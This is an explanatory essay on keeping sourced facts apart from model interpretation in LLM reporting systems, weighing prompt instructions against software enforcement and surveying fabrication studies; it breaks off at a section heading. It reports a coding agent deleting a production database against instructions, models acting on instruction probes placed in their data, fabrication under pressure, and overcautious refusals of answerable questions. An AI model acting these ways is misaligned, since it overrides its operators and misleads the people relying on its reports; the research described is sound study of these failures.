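# Keeping Facts and Interpretation Apart in Language Model Systems: Prompt Instructions and Software Enforcement

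## Facts, interpretation and the ways to keep them apart

Many software systems use a language model to report on documents or data, such as a maintenance log, a court judgment or the output of a statistical analysis. Readers want to know what the source contains, and they usually also want help interpreting it. The same model often supplies both the facts and the interpretation, sometimes in one sentence. Readers who cannot tell which statements come from the source and which ones the model added have no good way to decide how far to rely on either. The two broad remedies are to instruct the model, in ordinary language, not to invent facts, and to build software around the model that prevents invented facts from being presented as sourced ones.

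### What a language model does

A large language model is a neural network, trained on large collections of text, that generates new text by predicting what comes next. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, defines it similarly. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("un", "believ" and "able" are three tokens). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the model as repeatedly sampling the next token, given the input and the text generated so far.

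The prompt is the text that goes into the model, such as instructions, the user's question, earlier conversation and retrieved documents. It includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The software puts the system prompt in front of every request, and users normally do not see it (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives a limit of 400,000 tokens for OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5. This is about 300,000 English words, at the rough rate of 0.75 words per token given in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026).

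The documents reach the model as tokens in the context window, alongside the instructions for how to treat them. The sampling step does not mark whether a token was copied from the documents or was merely likely to follow the preceding words. A pressure of 6.2 bar copied from a log and an invented pressure of 7.1 bar are generated the same way and look the same in the output.

### A log for pump 3

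The invented log below, which covers one night for pump 3, illustrates the distinctions. The operator on shift types the remarks and grades each event for severity, with higher numbers for worse events.

| Entry | Time | Pressure | Event or remark | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 02:10 | 6.2 bar | "seal weeping" | 2 |
| A2 | 03:40 | no entry | stopped by operator | 3 |
| A3 | 05:15 | 5.1 bar | restarted | 1 |

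The log is the *source record*, the documents or data from which the system should report. A *source fact* is a statement or value that the source record contains and anyone can check there, such as "6.2 bar at 02:10". It may still be false, for instance if the gauge was stuck. A *derived fact* follows from source facts by a fixed rule, as a sum or a duration does. "Pump 3 was stopped for 95 minutes" is not in the log, but it follows from subtracting 03:40 from 05:15.

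An *interpretation* is a judgement that goes beyond the source record, such as a cause, a classification or a forecast. "The seal is failing" is an interpretation. An *invented fact*, or fabrication, is a statement that is presented as a fact from the source record but does not appear there, such as "the seal was replaced". That statement is very plausible, because a replacement would appear in a log as something like a stop of an hour and a half followed by a restart at lower severity.

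Neither of those last two statements is in the log, but the report presents them differently. An engineer who reads "the seal is failing" can see that somebody has drawn a conclusion and can ask what it is based on. "The seal was replaced" reads as the record of an event, so the same engineer might cancel an inspection. If the model had written "the operator may have replaced the seal during the stop", the sentence would count as an interpretation, though a weakly supported one.

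*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a test that helps in sorting statements. A statement $s$ is attributable to a set of passages $P$ if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to $P$, $s$". By design, the test does not judge whether $s$ is true. It admits derived facts as well as source facts. One of the paper's examples gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the candidate statement is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the paper lists the case as difficult because it assumes that the trilogy consists of those three films and that all the times refer to the theatrical editions. The figure of 95 minutes for pump 3 depends on similar assumptions, namely that one clock produced both times and that nobody ran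 the pump in between without logging it. It is therefore useful to keep derived facts apart from source facts. Software has to look up a source fact, but it has to calculate a derived one, using a rule and inputs that somebody chose.

### Hard cases

A faithful paraphrase still counts as a source fact. If the log has "seal weeping" and the report has "the seal was leaking slowly", the report's statement passes the "according to" test, although no comparison of characters will match the two. *SEVA* (2026), which describes an automatic verifier for such claims, gives one example on each side of the line. The claim that a company is "headquartered in San Francisco" is attributable to a source that puts its main office there, but the claim that a study had participants "from 12 countries" is not attributable to a source with volunteers from 8. Between such clear cases, whether a paraphrase is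 faithful depends on what its words mean. "The seal was leaking badly" is not true to the log, but "the seal was leaking" is, even though it omits the slowness.

Rounding is easier to check because it follows a fixed rule. "About 6 bar" is a derived fact, and a program can confirm it by rounding 6.2 to the nearest whole number. Rounding 6.2 cannot give "6.3 bar", so a program can reject that figure. A correctly rounded number can still do harm. If the safe limit for the pump were 6.1 bar, "about 6 bar" would hide that the reading was above it, so a developer has to decide in advance how much rounding to allow and for which values.

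The operator's "severity 2" is a judgement, and under the definitions above it would be an interpretation if the system had made it. Because the operator made it and the log contains it, "The operator graded the 02:10 event severity 2" is a source fact about what the operator recorded. Problems arise when the system leaves out the attribution. *FactAppeal* (2025), a scheme for annotating news reports, separates sentences that only report what someone said from sentences that use the speaker as a reason to accept a factual claim. "The leak was minor, as the operator's grade of 2 confirms" is the second kind, and its conclusion is the system's own. The system can avoid this by keeping each judgement attributed to the person who made it. In *Notes2Skills* (2026), which turns laboratory notebooks into guidance for software agents, each item has a link to the original passage and a label for how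 certain the note's author was. According to the paper, the link allows comparison with the passage but does not certify that the statement is true.

The last case is "at 05:15 pump 3 was running at 5.1 bar, severity 1". Every part of it is a source fact, but a manager who received only that sentence would not learn of the leak or the stop. The definitions classify single statements, so they cannot be used to detect a misleading selection of facts. *JANUS* (2026) tests for this by recording which favourable and adverse facts a model includes.

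Philosophers of science have long doubted that any observation is free of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), which traces the idea that seeing is "theory laden" to Norwood Hanson in 1958, gives two examples. A thermometer reading supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if certain assumptions about thermometers hold, and a number in a notebook is of little use to someone who lacks the background to recognise it as a temperature. On this view, "6.2 bar" already depends on a theory of pressure gauges, and "seal weeping" depends on more theory, since somebody saw moisture and inferred where it came from. Facts can still be separated from interpretation relative to a source record, because this only requires checking whether the log has "6.2 bar" at 02:10, and two engineers who disagree about the gauge can agree about that.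 Reading the entry does take some background, including at least an understanding of decimal points and units. But Kosso's *Observation* (1998) suggests that an observation may rest on theories other than the one it serves to test, and opinions about the seal don't depend on decimal notation.

### Three levels of assurance

With these definitions, a developer can write a rule that every pressure in the report must be a source fact. The developer still needs a way to make the rule hold. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 496 places in 40 open-source programs where the code sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. It treats each place as needing a contract, the set of conditions the rest of the program relies on, and grades every condition by how strongly the program enforces it.

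At the lowest level, *prompt-only*, the program states the rule to the model but never verifies that the model followed it. For pump 3, the system prompt might include "report only pressures that appear in the log". This is a *requested boundary*, and it fails whenever the model errs or other text in the prompt contradicts the rule. Such boundaries are common. Weng and colleagues found no verification for 67% of the rules they identified in prompts.

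A *code-checked* rule is one that a program tests on the model's output, rejecting or repairing any violation. For example, after the model drafts the report, a program extracts each pressure, compares it with the log and rejects the draft if any pressure does not match. Weng and colleagues say that such a rule fails only if the check has a bug, but "bug" must then include a check that tests too little. A program that only searched the log for the string "6.2" would accept "6.2 bar at 05:15" even though the log gives that pressure for a different time.

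*What Are the Facts?* (2025), a project on criminal-court opinions, combines prompt instructions with software enforcement. Its prompt directed a model to extract the facts a court had established and to leave out the court's legal evaluations. The model occasionally produced text that was not in the opinion, particularly around special characters and rare legal terms, so the researchers added a function that aligns the output with the original wording. The function does not test whether a sentence is a finding of fact or a legal evaluation, so the system depends on the prompt for that distinction.

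At the strongest level, *capability-bound*, the model has no means of breaking the rule. For pump 3, the model might write "the pressure was [A1 pressure]", and a program would fill in the number from the log. Because the model doesn't write the value, it cannot get it wrong, though it could still point to the wrong entry. In *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), a design for statistical reports, a program produces all the numerical content directly from the evidence, and the model writes only short connecting paragraphs. A related technique, *constrained decoding*, blocks every token that would break a formal rule as the model generates text. According to Weng and colleagues, a capability-bound rule does not fail. This is true of the rule as defined, but the developer may have withheld the wrong capability. If the model may also write free sentences around the placeholder, it can type "7.1 bar"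 there.

Code-checked and capability-bound rules both create an *enforced boundary*, which software upholds whatever the model writes. An enforced boundary also needs a policy for statements that a check cannot confirm. A system *fails closed* if it withholds such statements or marks them as unverified. The design in *Provenance Before Prose* applies this policy to the form of a report, producing no report if the model's part is malformed or lacks a required section.

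### Which rules code can decide

Some rules cannot be enforced at the strongest level. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, explains why by placing rules on a scale from strict to fuzzy, according to how precisely they are defined, and enforcement on a scale from soft to hard. A hard mechanism is deterministic and often comes with guarantees, while a soft one relies on a machine-learning model and may fail on any given occasion. A list of forbidden words is a strict rule that a few lines of code can enforce. "Prevent hateful speech" is a fuzzy rule, usually enforced by a trained classifier, which is a soft mechanism. Baracaldo considers both pairings sound. Where no deterministic mechanism exists, as with a rule against flattering the user, a soft one is the best available.

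Baracaldo objects to relying on soft enforcement for a strict rule when hard enforcement is available. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the developer writes the rule into the prompt and hopes the model follows it. The method is appealing because it can be used for any rule that can be put into words. Her leading case is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing, where ordinary access control would have prevented the loss. Weng and colleagues describe a milder instance in TradingAgents, a financial analysis program whose prompt asks for at most eight indicators with exact names. A program could easily check both requirements, but the code checks only whether the reply contains a request to use a tool. Baracaldo accepts such prompts as guidance but objects to treating them as enforcement.

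Prompt-only rules are soft on her scale, and capability-bound rules are hard. Where a check falls depends on its method. Enforcement is hard if the program compares numbers, but soft if it uses a second language model to judge whether the draft looks accurate. Baracaldo also classifies enforcement by where in the system it happens. For the pump report, software could act on the log entries before the model receives them, on the draft afterwards, or on both.

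"The value equals the source" is a strict rule. Write $R(e,f)$ for the value that the source record has in field $f$ of entry $e$. A claim that entry $e$ has the value $v$ in field $f$ is correct exactly when

$$v = R(e,f).$$

To check "6.2 bar at 02:10", the program looks up $R(\text{A1}, \text{pressure})$, finds 6.2 and compares it with the claimed value. Any two correct programs will give the same result. A derived fact needs one more step, $v = g(R(e_1,f_1), R(e_2,f_2))$, where $g$ is a rule that somebody fixed beforehand, here the subtraction of one time from another. The lookup works only if the program can identify which entry a claim is about. A *provenance label* supplies that information. It is data attached to a statement that records where the statement came from and who or what produced it.

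Code has nothing comparable to check when the rule is "the reading is fair". The weeping, the operator's decision to stop the pump and the grade of 3 all support the reading "the seal is failing". However, the pump restarted at severity 1, and the log has no further remark about the seal. The lower pressure after the restart could mean a worsening leak or a deliberate change of setting. Two competent engineers can disagree about the same three entries, and no field in the log would settle it. A program could usefully confirm that the report cites real entries and mentions A3, but a report could pass both checks and still be unfair.

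*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) separates factual checks from judgements of quality in its evaluation. A script matches every number in a model's report to the evidence record "at the reported precision", so a rounded figure can pass. The script also compares statements about the state of the tool and the direction of trends with values computed beforehand. People with machining experience judge clarity, overall quality and usefulness in deciding what to do. Jing (2026) makes the corresponding argument for scholarship in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* He imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every factual check passes, but none of the checks tests the central causal judgement, which merely repeats a secondary author and ignores the counterevidence in the primary materials.

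A developer can turn a question of interpretation into a question of fact by defining a rule that code can apply. The machining script can check a statement about tool wear because an earlier computation has already assigned the tool to a category, which the report only has to repeat. The pump's engineers could likewise decide that a seal "is failing" whenever two entries in one night mention weeping. "The seal is failing" would then be a derived fact that code could always check, and it would be false for this log. Choosing the rule would still take judgement, because the engineers would have to decide whether two mentions of weeping are a fair sign of a failing seal.

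## What an instruction not to invent facts achieves

Developers who want the pump report to contain only logged pressures usually start by adding a sentence to the prompt, because this is easy to do. The instruction often helps, sometimes a great deal, but it can't guarantee the result because of how a model turns a prompt into text.

### How an instruction changes the output

At each step a language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The usual rule for converting the scores into probabilities is

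$$P(i \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $c$ is everything in the context window, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the developer can set. An instruction is part of $c$, so adding one changes the scores and therefore the probabilities. But $e^{z_i/T}$ is positive for any finite score, so no instruction can reduce a token's probability to zero. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it also stays above zero.

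The log for pump 3 has no pressure for 03:40. Suppose that a model asked for that pressure answers "not recorded" 70% of the time and invents a figure 30% of the time. Adding the instruction "report only pressures that appear in the log" might change the split to 97% and 3%. (These percentages are made up.) The model would then invent a pressure a tenth as often, but still in about one report in 33. Constrained decoding, by contrast, sets the probability of the blocked tokens to exactly zero.

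Sampling settings can also remove outputs. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, and at a temperature of zero the software takes the most likely token each time. But these settings select by probability, so if an invented figure is the most likely continuation, a model at temperature zero would produce it every time. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of them, and a higher temperature did better in the other 48, often by a small margin. Temperature zero also made some models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly. With 200,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.7 did so in 2.59% of replies at temperature zero and 0.05% at a temperature of 1.

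### One stream for instructions and source text

The model receives the instruction and the log as one sequence of tokens, and its training also influences which tokens it produces next. If its training text often mentioned new seals after pump stops, "the seal was replaced" becomes a likely continuation whether or not the log supports it. An instruction to use only the log therefore depends on the model to distinguish the instruction from the log and recognize which continuations the log doesn't support.

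Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well models separate instructions from data. They describe a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, whose output is a probability distribution over texts. To test it, they take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short text that could serve as an instruction. They first join the probe to the instructions, which gives the output distribution $P_I = g(s+x, d)$, and then to the data, which gives $P_D = g(s, x+d)$. The separation score is the average difference between the two:

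$$\text{separation}(g) = \text{average of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_I \,\|\, P_D) \text{ over all test cases}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a model joined its two inputs into one string, the score would be zero because moving the probe would make no difference. A model that never acted on text in its data input should get a high score.

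Computing separation exactly would require going through every possible output, so the researchers estimate it from single words. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." The word "murder" will almost certainly appear if the model acts on the probe, and almost certainly won't if the model only classifies the text. The estimate is the share of probes that the model does not act on when they are in the data, counting only probes that it does act on when they are in the instructions.

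On 9,160 such items, nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). Even the best of them acted on more than a quarter of the probes in its data. More capable models did no better, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4. Rewording the prompt and further training either did little to improve separation or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test concerns obeying text rather than inventing facts, but it does show that the models could not reliably tell what role a piece of text was meant to play.

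*ASIDE* (2025), a later paper with the same first author, changes the model instead of the prompt. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word has a different embedding in data than in an instruction. Models trained with this change separated instructions from data much better and remained as useful. A developer who only sends prompts to another company's model can't make this change.

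*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) examines a case in which nothing marks where the source text ends. A user asks for an edit, pastes the text and types a casual remark underneath. The model makes an error if it includes the remark in the edited text. In one example, the remark was "I barely slept last night", and the revised technical question began "After a sleepless night". The study tested 20 models from 10 laboratories on 300 editing tasks. With only a line break before the remark, the models' error rates ranged from 7.7% to 66.7%, and an extra blank line didn't significantly reduce the rate for any model.

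Markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the errors in 19 models. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought error rates down to between 0% and 12%, with no detected errors in ten models. GPT-5.6-sol's rate fell from 32.0% with a line break to 11.7% with markers and 0% with markers and the instruction. The scorer may have missed some paraphrases, but an instruction can work very well when markers show exactly what it applies to.

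In 17 models, remarks that suited the pasted text, such as a code comment below some code, got into the edited version significantly more often than remarks that didn't. An invented log entry would also suit the log, and no marker would set it apart, so it may be harder to keep out than a stray remark about sleep, though the study didn't test this.

### What changes inside the model

An instruction might help a model detect that a fact is missing, or it might only make the model more likely to report the gap. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to separate these effects using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. Fabrication here means presenting a solution to an unsolvable problem.

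Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The researchers trained two simple classifiers, or probes, on the hidden states of seven models. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is solvable. The verbalization probe predicts whether the model's written answer treats it as solvable, as judged by a second language model. Both probes did better than chance for every model. They relied on different directions in the hidden states, which suggests that the model represents these two properties at least partly separately.

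The researchers then replaced the standard prompt with prompts hinting that the problem might be unsolvable. Models declined more of the unsolvable problems and still declined few of the solvable ones. On unsolvable problems, the hints changed the verbalization probe's prediction much more often than the knowledge probe's. For Gemma-4-31B under the stronger of two hints, only the verbalization prediction changed in 55.2% of cases, only the knowledge prediction in 8.4%, and both in 6.7%. The difference was statistically significant in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with the milder hint, where only the verbalization prediction changed in 18.9% of cases and only the knowledge prediction in 17.6%.

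If this carries over to documents, an instruction should help most when the model's hidden states already reflect that the log has no pressure for 03:40. It should help less when the model has misread the log and assigned the 05:15 pressure to the earlier time. But the knowledge probe was weak for some models and may have missed changes, and a problem with a missing premise differs from a log with a missing reading. Xiros and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Slobodkin and colleagues that used questions about passages of text, a task closer to the pump report. In that study, a hint that some questions had no answer made the models much better at declining the unanswerable ones, but it also visibly rearranged the hidden states.

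### Tests on medical text

Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) measured the effect of a cautionary prompt on six models, using 300 short clinical cases that each contained one made-up detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. They counted a failure when a model repeated or elaborated on the false detail. The average failure rate fell from about 66% to 44% when the prompt told the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty. The rate for GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 53% to 23%.

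This is a large effect, but it leaves a great many failures. The test differs from the pump report because the made-up disease is in the case description. Under the definitions used for pump 3, that makes it a source fact that happens to be false. A model that repeats it has reported the source correctly, and only starts inventing when it adds an explanation of the disease or a treatment for it. An instruction to report only what the source contains would not help a model spot the false detail, because nothing in the case contradicts it. The model has to rely on what it learned about medicine in training.

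Hallucination rates are much lower in ordinary clinical notes than in the test by Omar and colleagues, which is unsurprising because they put a trap in every case. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences of model-written notes from 18 versions of a system, and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. By refining the prompts and the workflow, they got major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers. Because they changed both, the result doesn't show how much the wording of the prompt contributed.

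### Questions that the documents don't answer

The blank at 03:40 in the pump log poses a different problem, because the source doesn't contain the information. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tests models on such gaps. A program first fills a database with fictional people, companies and contracts, then uses templates to turn it into leases, field reports and staff evaluations, so the tester knows exactly what the documents contain. Some questions are about a person or company that appears in none of the documents. Others ask for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The only correct answer is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent, and the fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong.

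In the larger 2026 study, Roig ran the test on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of the four temperatures, and the runs used 172 billion tokens in total.

| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
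| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

These are best-case rates, because Roig used the temperature and hardware at which each model fabricated least. The median model still invented an answer to about a quarter of the questions at 32,000 tokens. The last row partly reflects a change of models, since Roig didn't test GLM 4.5 at 200,000 tokens. Between the shortest and longest lengths, the rate rose from 7.04% to 10.25% for Qwen3 Next and from 7.04% to 69.53% for GLM 4.6.

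Two models that were about equally good at finding facts invented them at very different rates. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B each answered about nine in ten questions correctly when a single document held the answer. When the documents held no answer, GLM 4.5 Air invented one 3.37% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.50%. A developer who tests only with questions the documents can answer would think the two models equally reliable.

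By contrast, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, reports no invented details in 5,760 answers from five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models answered questions about a fictional world of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, described in documents of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Each question was about a detail that the text never states for the entity in question.

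Declining to answer counts as correct on these questions, so a model that declined every question would also get a perfect score. Eliav acknowledges this, but declining everything can't explain the whole result, because the same models answered at least 98% of questions correctly when the text contained the fact, at lengths up to 64,000 tokens.

Refusals did become a problem when a question contained an error, such as when Eliav asked whether a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide and the text gave 412 thousand. The models rarely accepted such errors, at most 8.3% of the time in any test condition. As the documents got longer, however, they increasingly declined to answer instead of correcting the error. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens but 89.6% at 128,000, and Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% at 512,000. The other three models refused much less often, with Gemini Flash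 at 25.0% for the longest documents. Refusing to answer is safer than inventing a pressure, but it is still a failure when the log contains the answer.

The gap between Eliav's fabrication rate of zero and Roig's higher rates probably has several causes. Eliav's models are mostly newer, and Roig tested none of the proprietary ones, but two of Eliav's five were open-weight Qwen models, so this can't be the full explanation. Eliav found no fabrication at 128,000 tokens, where Roig's best model had a rate of 3.19%, so document length doesn't explain the gap. The questions also differed. Eliav asked only about missing details of things the text described, while Roig also asked about people and companies that did not exist.

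Prompt wording may also matter. Roig's questions came with format instructions such as "Reply with only the number", which could push a model to give a number when there isn't one. Eliav released the code but did not print the full prompt for these questions in the paper. Neither researcher ran the same questions with and without an instruction not to invent facts, so their rates describe models under particular prompts and can't show how much such an instruction contributes.

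Eliav's 8.3% and the 66% that Omar and colleagues found differ for a simpler reason. Eliav's documents contained the star's correct width, so a model could compare it with the incorrect one. The clinical cases used by Omar and colleagues had no correct version to compare with.

Small tests can also mislead. Only about a tenth of the 110 questions in Roig's first test at 32,000 tokens were about missing facts. Qwen3 Next fabricated answers to 40.9% of those, compared with 7.04% in the larger study. GLM 4.5's rate was 0.0% in the small test and 2.1% in a later comparison in the same paper. The larger study's best-case figures exaggerate the contrast for Qwen3 Next, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

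### When the prompt contains many rules

A real system prompt rarely has just one rule. In a separate experiment, Eliav asked the same five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules at once. A program could check every rule, such as starting with a certain word, staying within a length range or avoiding particular words.

With 10 rules, the share of essays that followed all of them ranged from 58.8% for the smaller Qwen model to 93.8% for Sonnet 5. With 40 rules, the highest share was 31.2%. With 80 rules, it was 1.9% for Gemini Flash, 0.6% for the smaller Qwen model and zero for three others. (The paper's abstract treats the two nonzero shares as zero.) With 120 rules, no essay followed them all. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others, so always putting them in one place won't fix the problem.

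An essay that broke a single rule out of 80 counted as a failure, and none of the rules was about facts. The results therefore don't show how often a model would break one particular rule, such as the one about pressures, but they suggest that long lists make individual rules harder to follow. If Sonnet 5 kept each rule independently and with the same probability, its 93.8% success rate at 10 rules would imply about 99.4% per rule, and about 60% of its essays would be perfect at 80 rules, but none were. Part of the reason may be that dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short essay, which wouldn't be a problem with a rule against inventing facts.

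### From one fact to a whole report

The same arithmetic applies to facts. Let $r$ be the probability that a model invents a value where the source record has none, and let $k$ be the number of such gaps that the report has to deal with. If the errors are independent, the model handles every gap correctly with probability $(1-r)^k$. The probability of at least one invented value is therefore

$$1-(1-r)^k$$

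The table gives this probability for the lowest rate Roig measured at each of the three document lengths, and for a hypothetical rate of 0.1%.

| Rate per gap ($r$) | 10 gaps | 50 gaps | 100 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1.19% | 11% | 45% | 70% |
| 3.19% | 28% | 80% | 96% |
| 10.25% | 66% | over 99% | over 99% |

The log for pump 3 has one missing pressure, so a rate of 1.19% would be tolerable for many purposes. A monthly report on a whole pumping station might have 50 missing readings, and at the same rate nearly half of these reports would contain at least one invented value.

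Roig's rates apply only to questions that the documents don't answer, so setting $k$ to the total number of facts in a report would overstate the risk. The clinical-note study's rate is per sentence, so there $k$ is the number of sentences. At 1.47%, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

Errors are often not independent. If a model misreads a column heading, it may get every value in that column wrong. Errors then concentrate in fewer reports, so the share of reports with at least one error is lower than the formula predicts, but the affected reports have more errors.

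A developer can also use the formula to work out what fabrication rate per gap a target requires. If no more than 1 report in 100 may contain an invented value, and each report has 50 gaps, the rate per gap can be at most about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The lowest rate in Roig's study is about 60 times as high. Eliav's 5,760 answers without a fabrication are compatible with a rate of 1 in 5,000, but also with a rate more than twice as high.

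## How a boundary fails when it is only requested

A fabrication rate is an average, and in some situations a model invents facts far more often. Several of these situations arise without anyone trying to trick the model. For example, an engineer may ask about an event that never happened, or the rule against inventing facts may have dropped out of the prompt hours earlier.

### Requests with a false assumption

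Suppose an engineer asks the system to "write up last night's seal replacement on pump 3", but the log has no record of one. Because the wording of the request implies that the replacement happened, a description of it is a likely continuation, and may be more likely than a correction.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested how models respond to such requests in programming. They wrote 270 requests that no code can satisfy, such as requests that name a nonexistent software package or ask for an algorithm that contradicts a theorem. They also wrote 91 similar requests that code can satisfy. Seventeen open-weight models, with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters, answered each request once. Another model judged the answers using a note that explained why each request was impossible, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

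In 54% of their answers to the impossible requests, the models wrote code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible. They declined in 31%, and the other 15% were acceptable, such as answers that corrected a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 satisfiable requests, so the low refusal rate didn't reflect a trade-off against too much caution.

Almost every model fabricated answers about fictional packages with plausible names. When a request named a nonexistent package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript, the models fabricated an answer 94% of the time. The rate was 87% for Rust and 63% for Python. Ten of the twelve npm requests led at least 16 of the 17 models to fabricate. Misspelled names of real packages led to fabrication only 14% of the time.

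One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with an installation command, usage examples, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate overall, described a different fictional package as a Microsoft product. Such answers look like ordinary documentation, and the programmer who asked already believes the package exists. An attacker can register the invented name, and anyone who runs the installation command then installs the attacker's code.

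About 66% of the hallucinated answers had no caveat at all. In another 19%, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. (These two figures are approximate, since the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of cases.)

The hallucination rate on requests for something theoretically impossible fell from 84% for the smallest group of models to 32% for the largest. On requests for nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This is consistent with models learning famous theorems from their training text but being unable to tell from memory whether a package with a particular name has been published. A program can check that in the registry.

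The wording of the request seemed to matter too. Requests for an internal documentation example led to hallucination 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so part of the difference may come from the requests themselves.

None of the ten request templates told the model not to invent anything, and the models could not consult a registry. The results therefore show how strongly a false assumption can influence an answer, but not how much an instruction would help. The pump report is an easier case because the log is in the prompt. Eliav's models were also given the relevant text, and they rarely accepted a false statement about it.

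### Pressure for an answer

A model that would normally report the 03:40 pressure as "not recorded" may supply a figure if the user insists on one. De and Pavuluri (2026) measured this in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, using transcripts that contain no information about the question.

The transcripts come from recordings of 51 volunteers, who each kept a hand in cold or warm water while reading standard sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." The volunteers mentioned their pain only in separate statements. To confirm that the other transcripts gave no information about pain, De and Pavuluri trained simple classifiers to predict it from either the sound of the voice or the words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the sound classifier scored 0.622. The word classifier scored 0.489, so a model that receives only the words can't do better than guess.

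The prompt told each of seven models to judge pain from the transcript alone, a requested boundary much like the one for the pump report. When the prompt also said that abstaining was acceptable, six models abstained on at least 99% of the uninformative transcripts, and the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, abstained on 91%. Without that permission, Llama abstained on only 58%, while the other models stayed at 97% or above.

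The researchers then added pressure to the prompt. One version said that a physician needed a rating immediately and that "refusing or abstaining is not an option". They tried three wordings of this demand on 51 transcripts, one from each volunteer. The last column of the table gives the share of trials in which the model stated a pain score with a confidence of at least 0.7.

| Model | Declined, ordinary prompts | Declined under pressure (average) | Range across the three wordings | Confident score under pressure |
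|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% | 92–100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% | 90–100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% | 29–100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% | 14–92% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% | 18–100% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% | 29–45% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% | 0–45% | 76% |

With one wording, GPT-5.2 declined only 18% of the time. De and Pavuluri stress that the other two wordings did not reproduce this drop, so a test with a single wording would have been misleading. With one of the others, GPT-5.2 declined every time. The average of 57% implies that it declined about 53% of the time with the remaining wording, so there was still a weaker effect. The rates for Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini varied about as widely. If a model declines after one insistent message, that is weak evidence that it will decline when the message is worded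 differently.

The models also differed in their stated confidence, which averaged 0.27 when GPT-5.2 gave a score and 0.77 when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Under the definitions used for pump 3, a score offered as a guess is a weakly supported interpretation, while a confident score looks like something the patient said. But the low confidence only helps if the reader sees it. In a follow-up test, every score that GPT-5.2 gave under pressure was 1, the lowest on the scale. If the software stored only the score, the patient's file would show almost no pain.

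The prompt tells the model both to rely on the transcript and to give a number, and these instructions contradict each other. Only the model's training determines which one it follows. The models reported their own confidence values, and several of the seven models are small or older, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer systems.

### Rules lost in a summary

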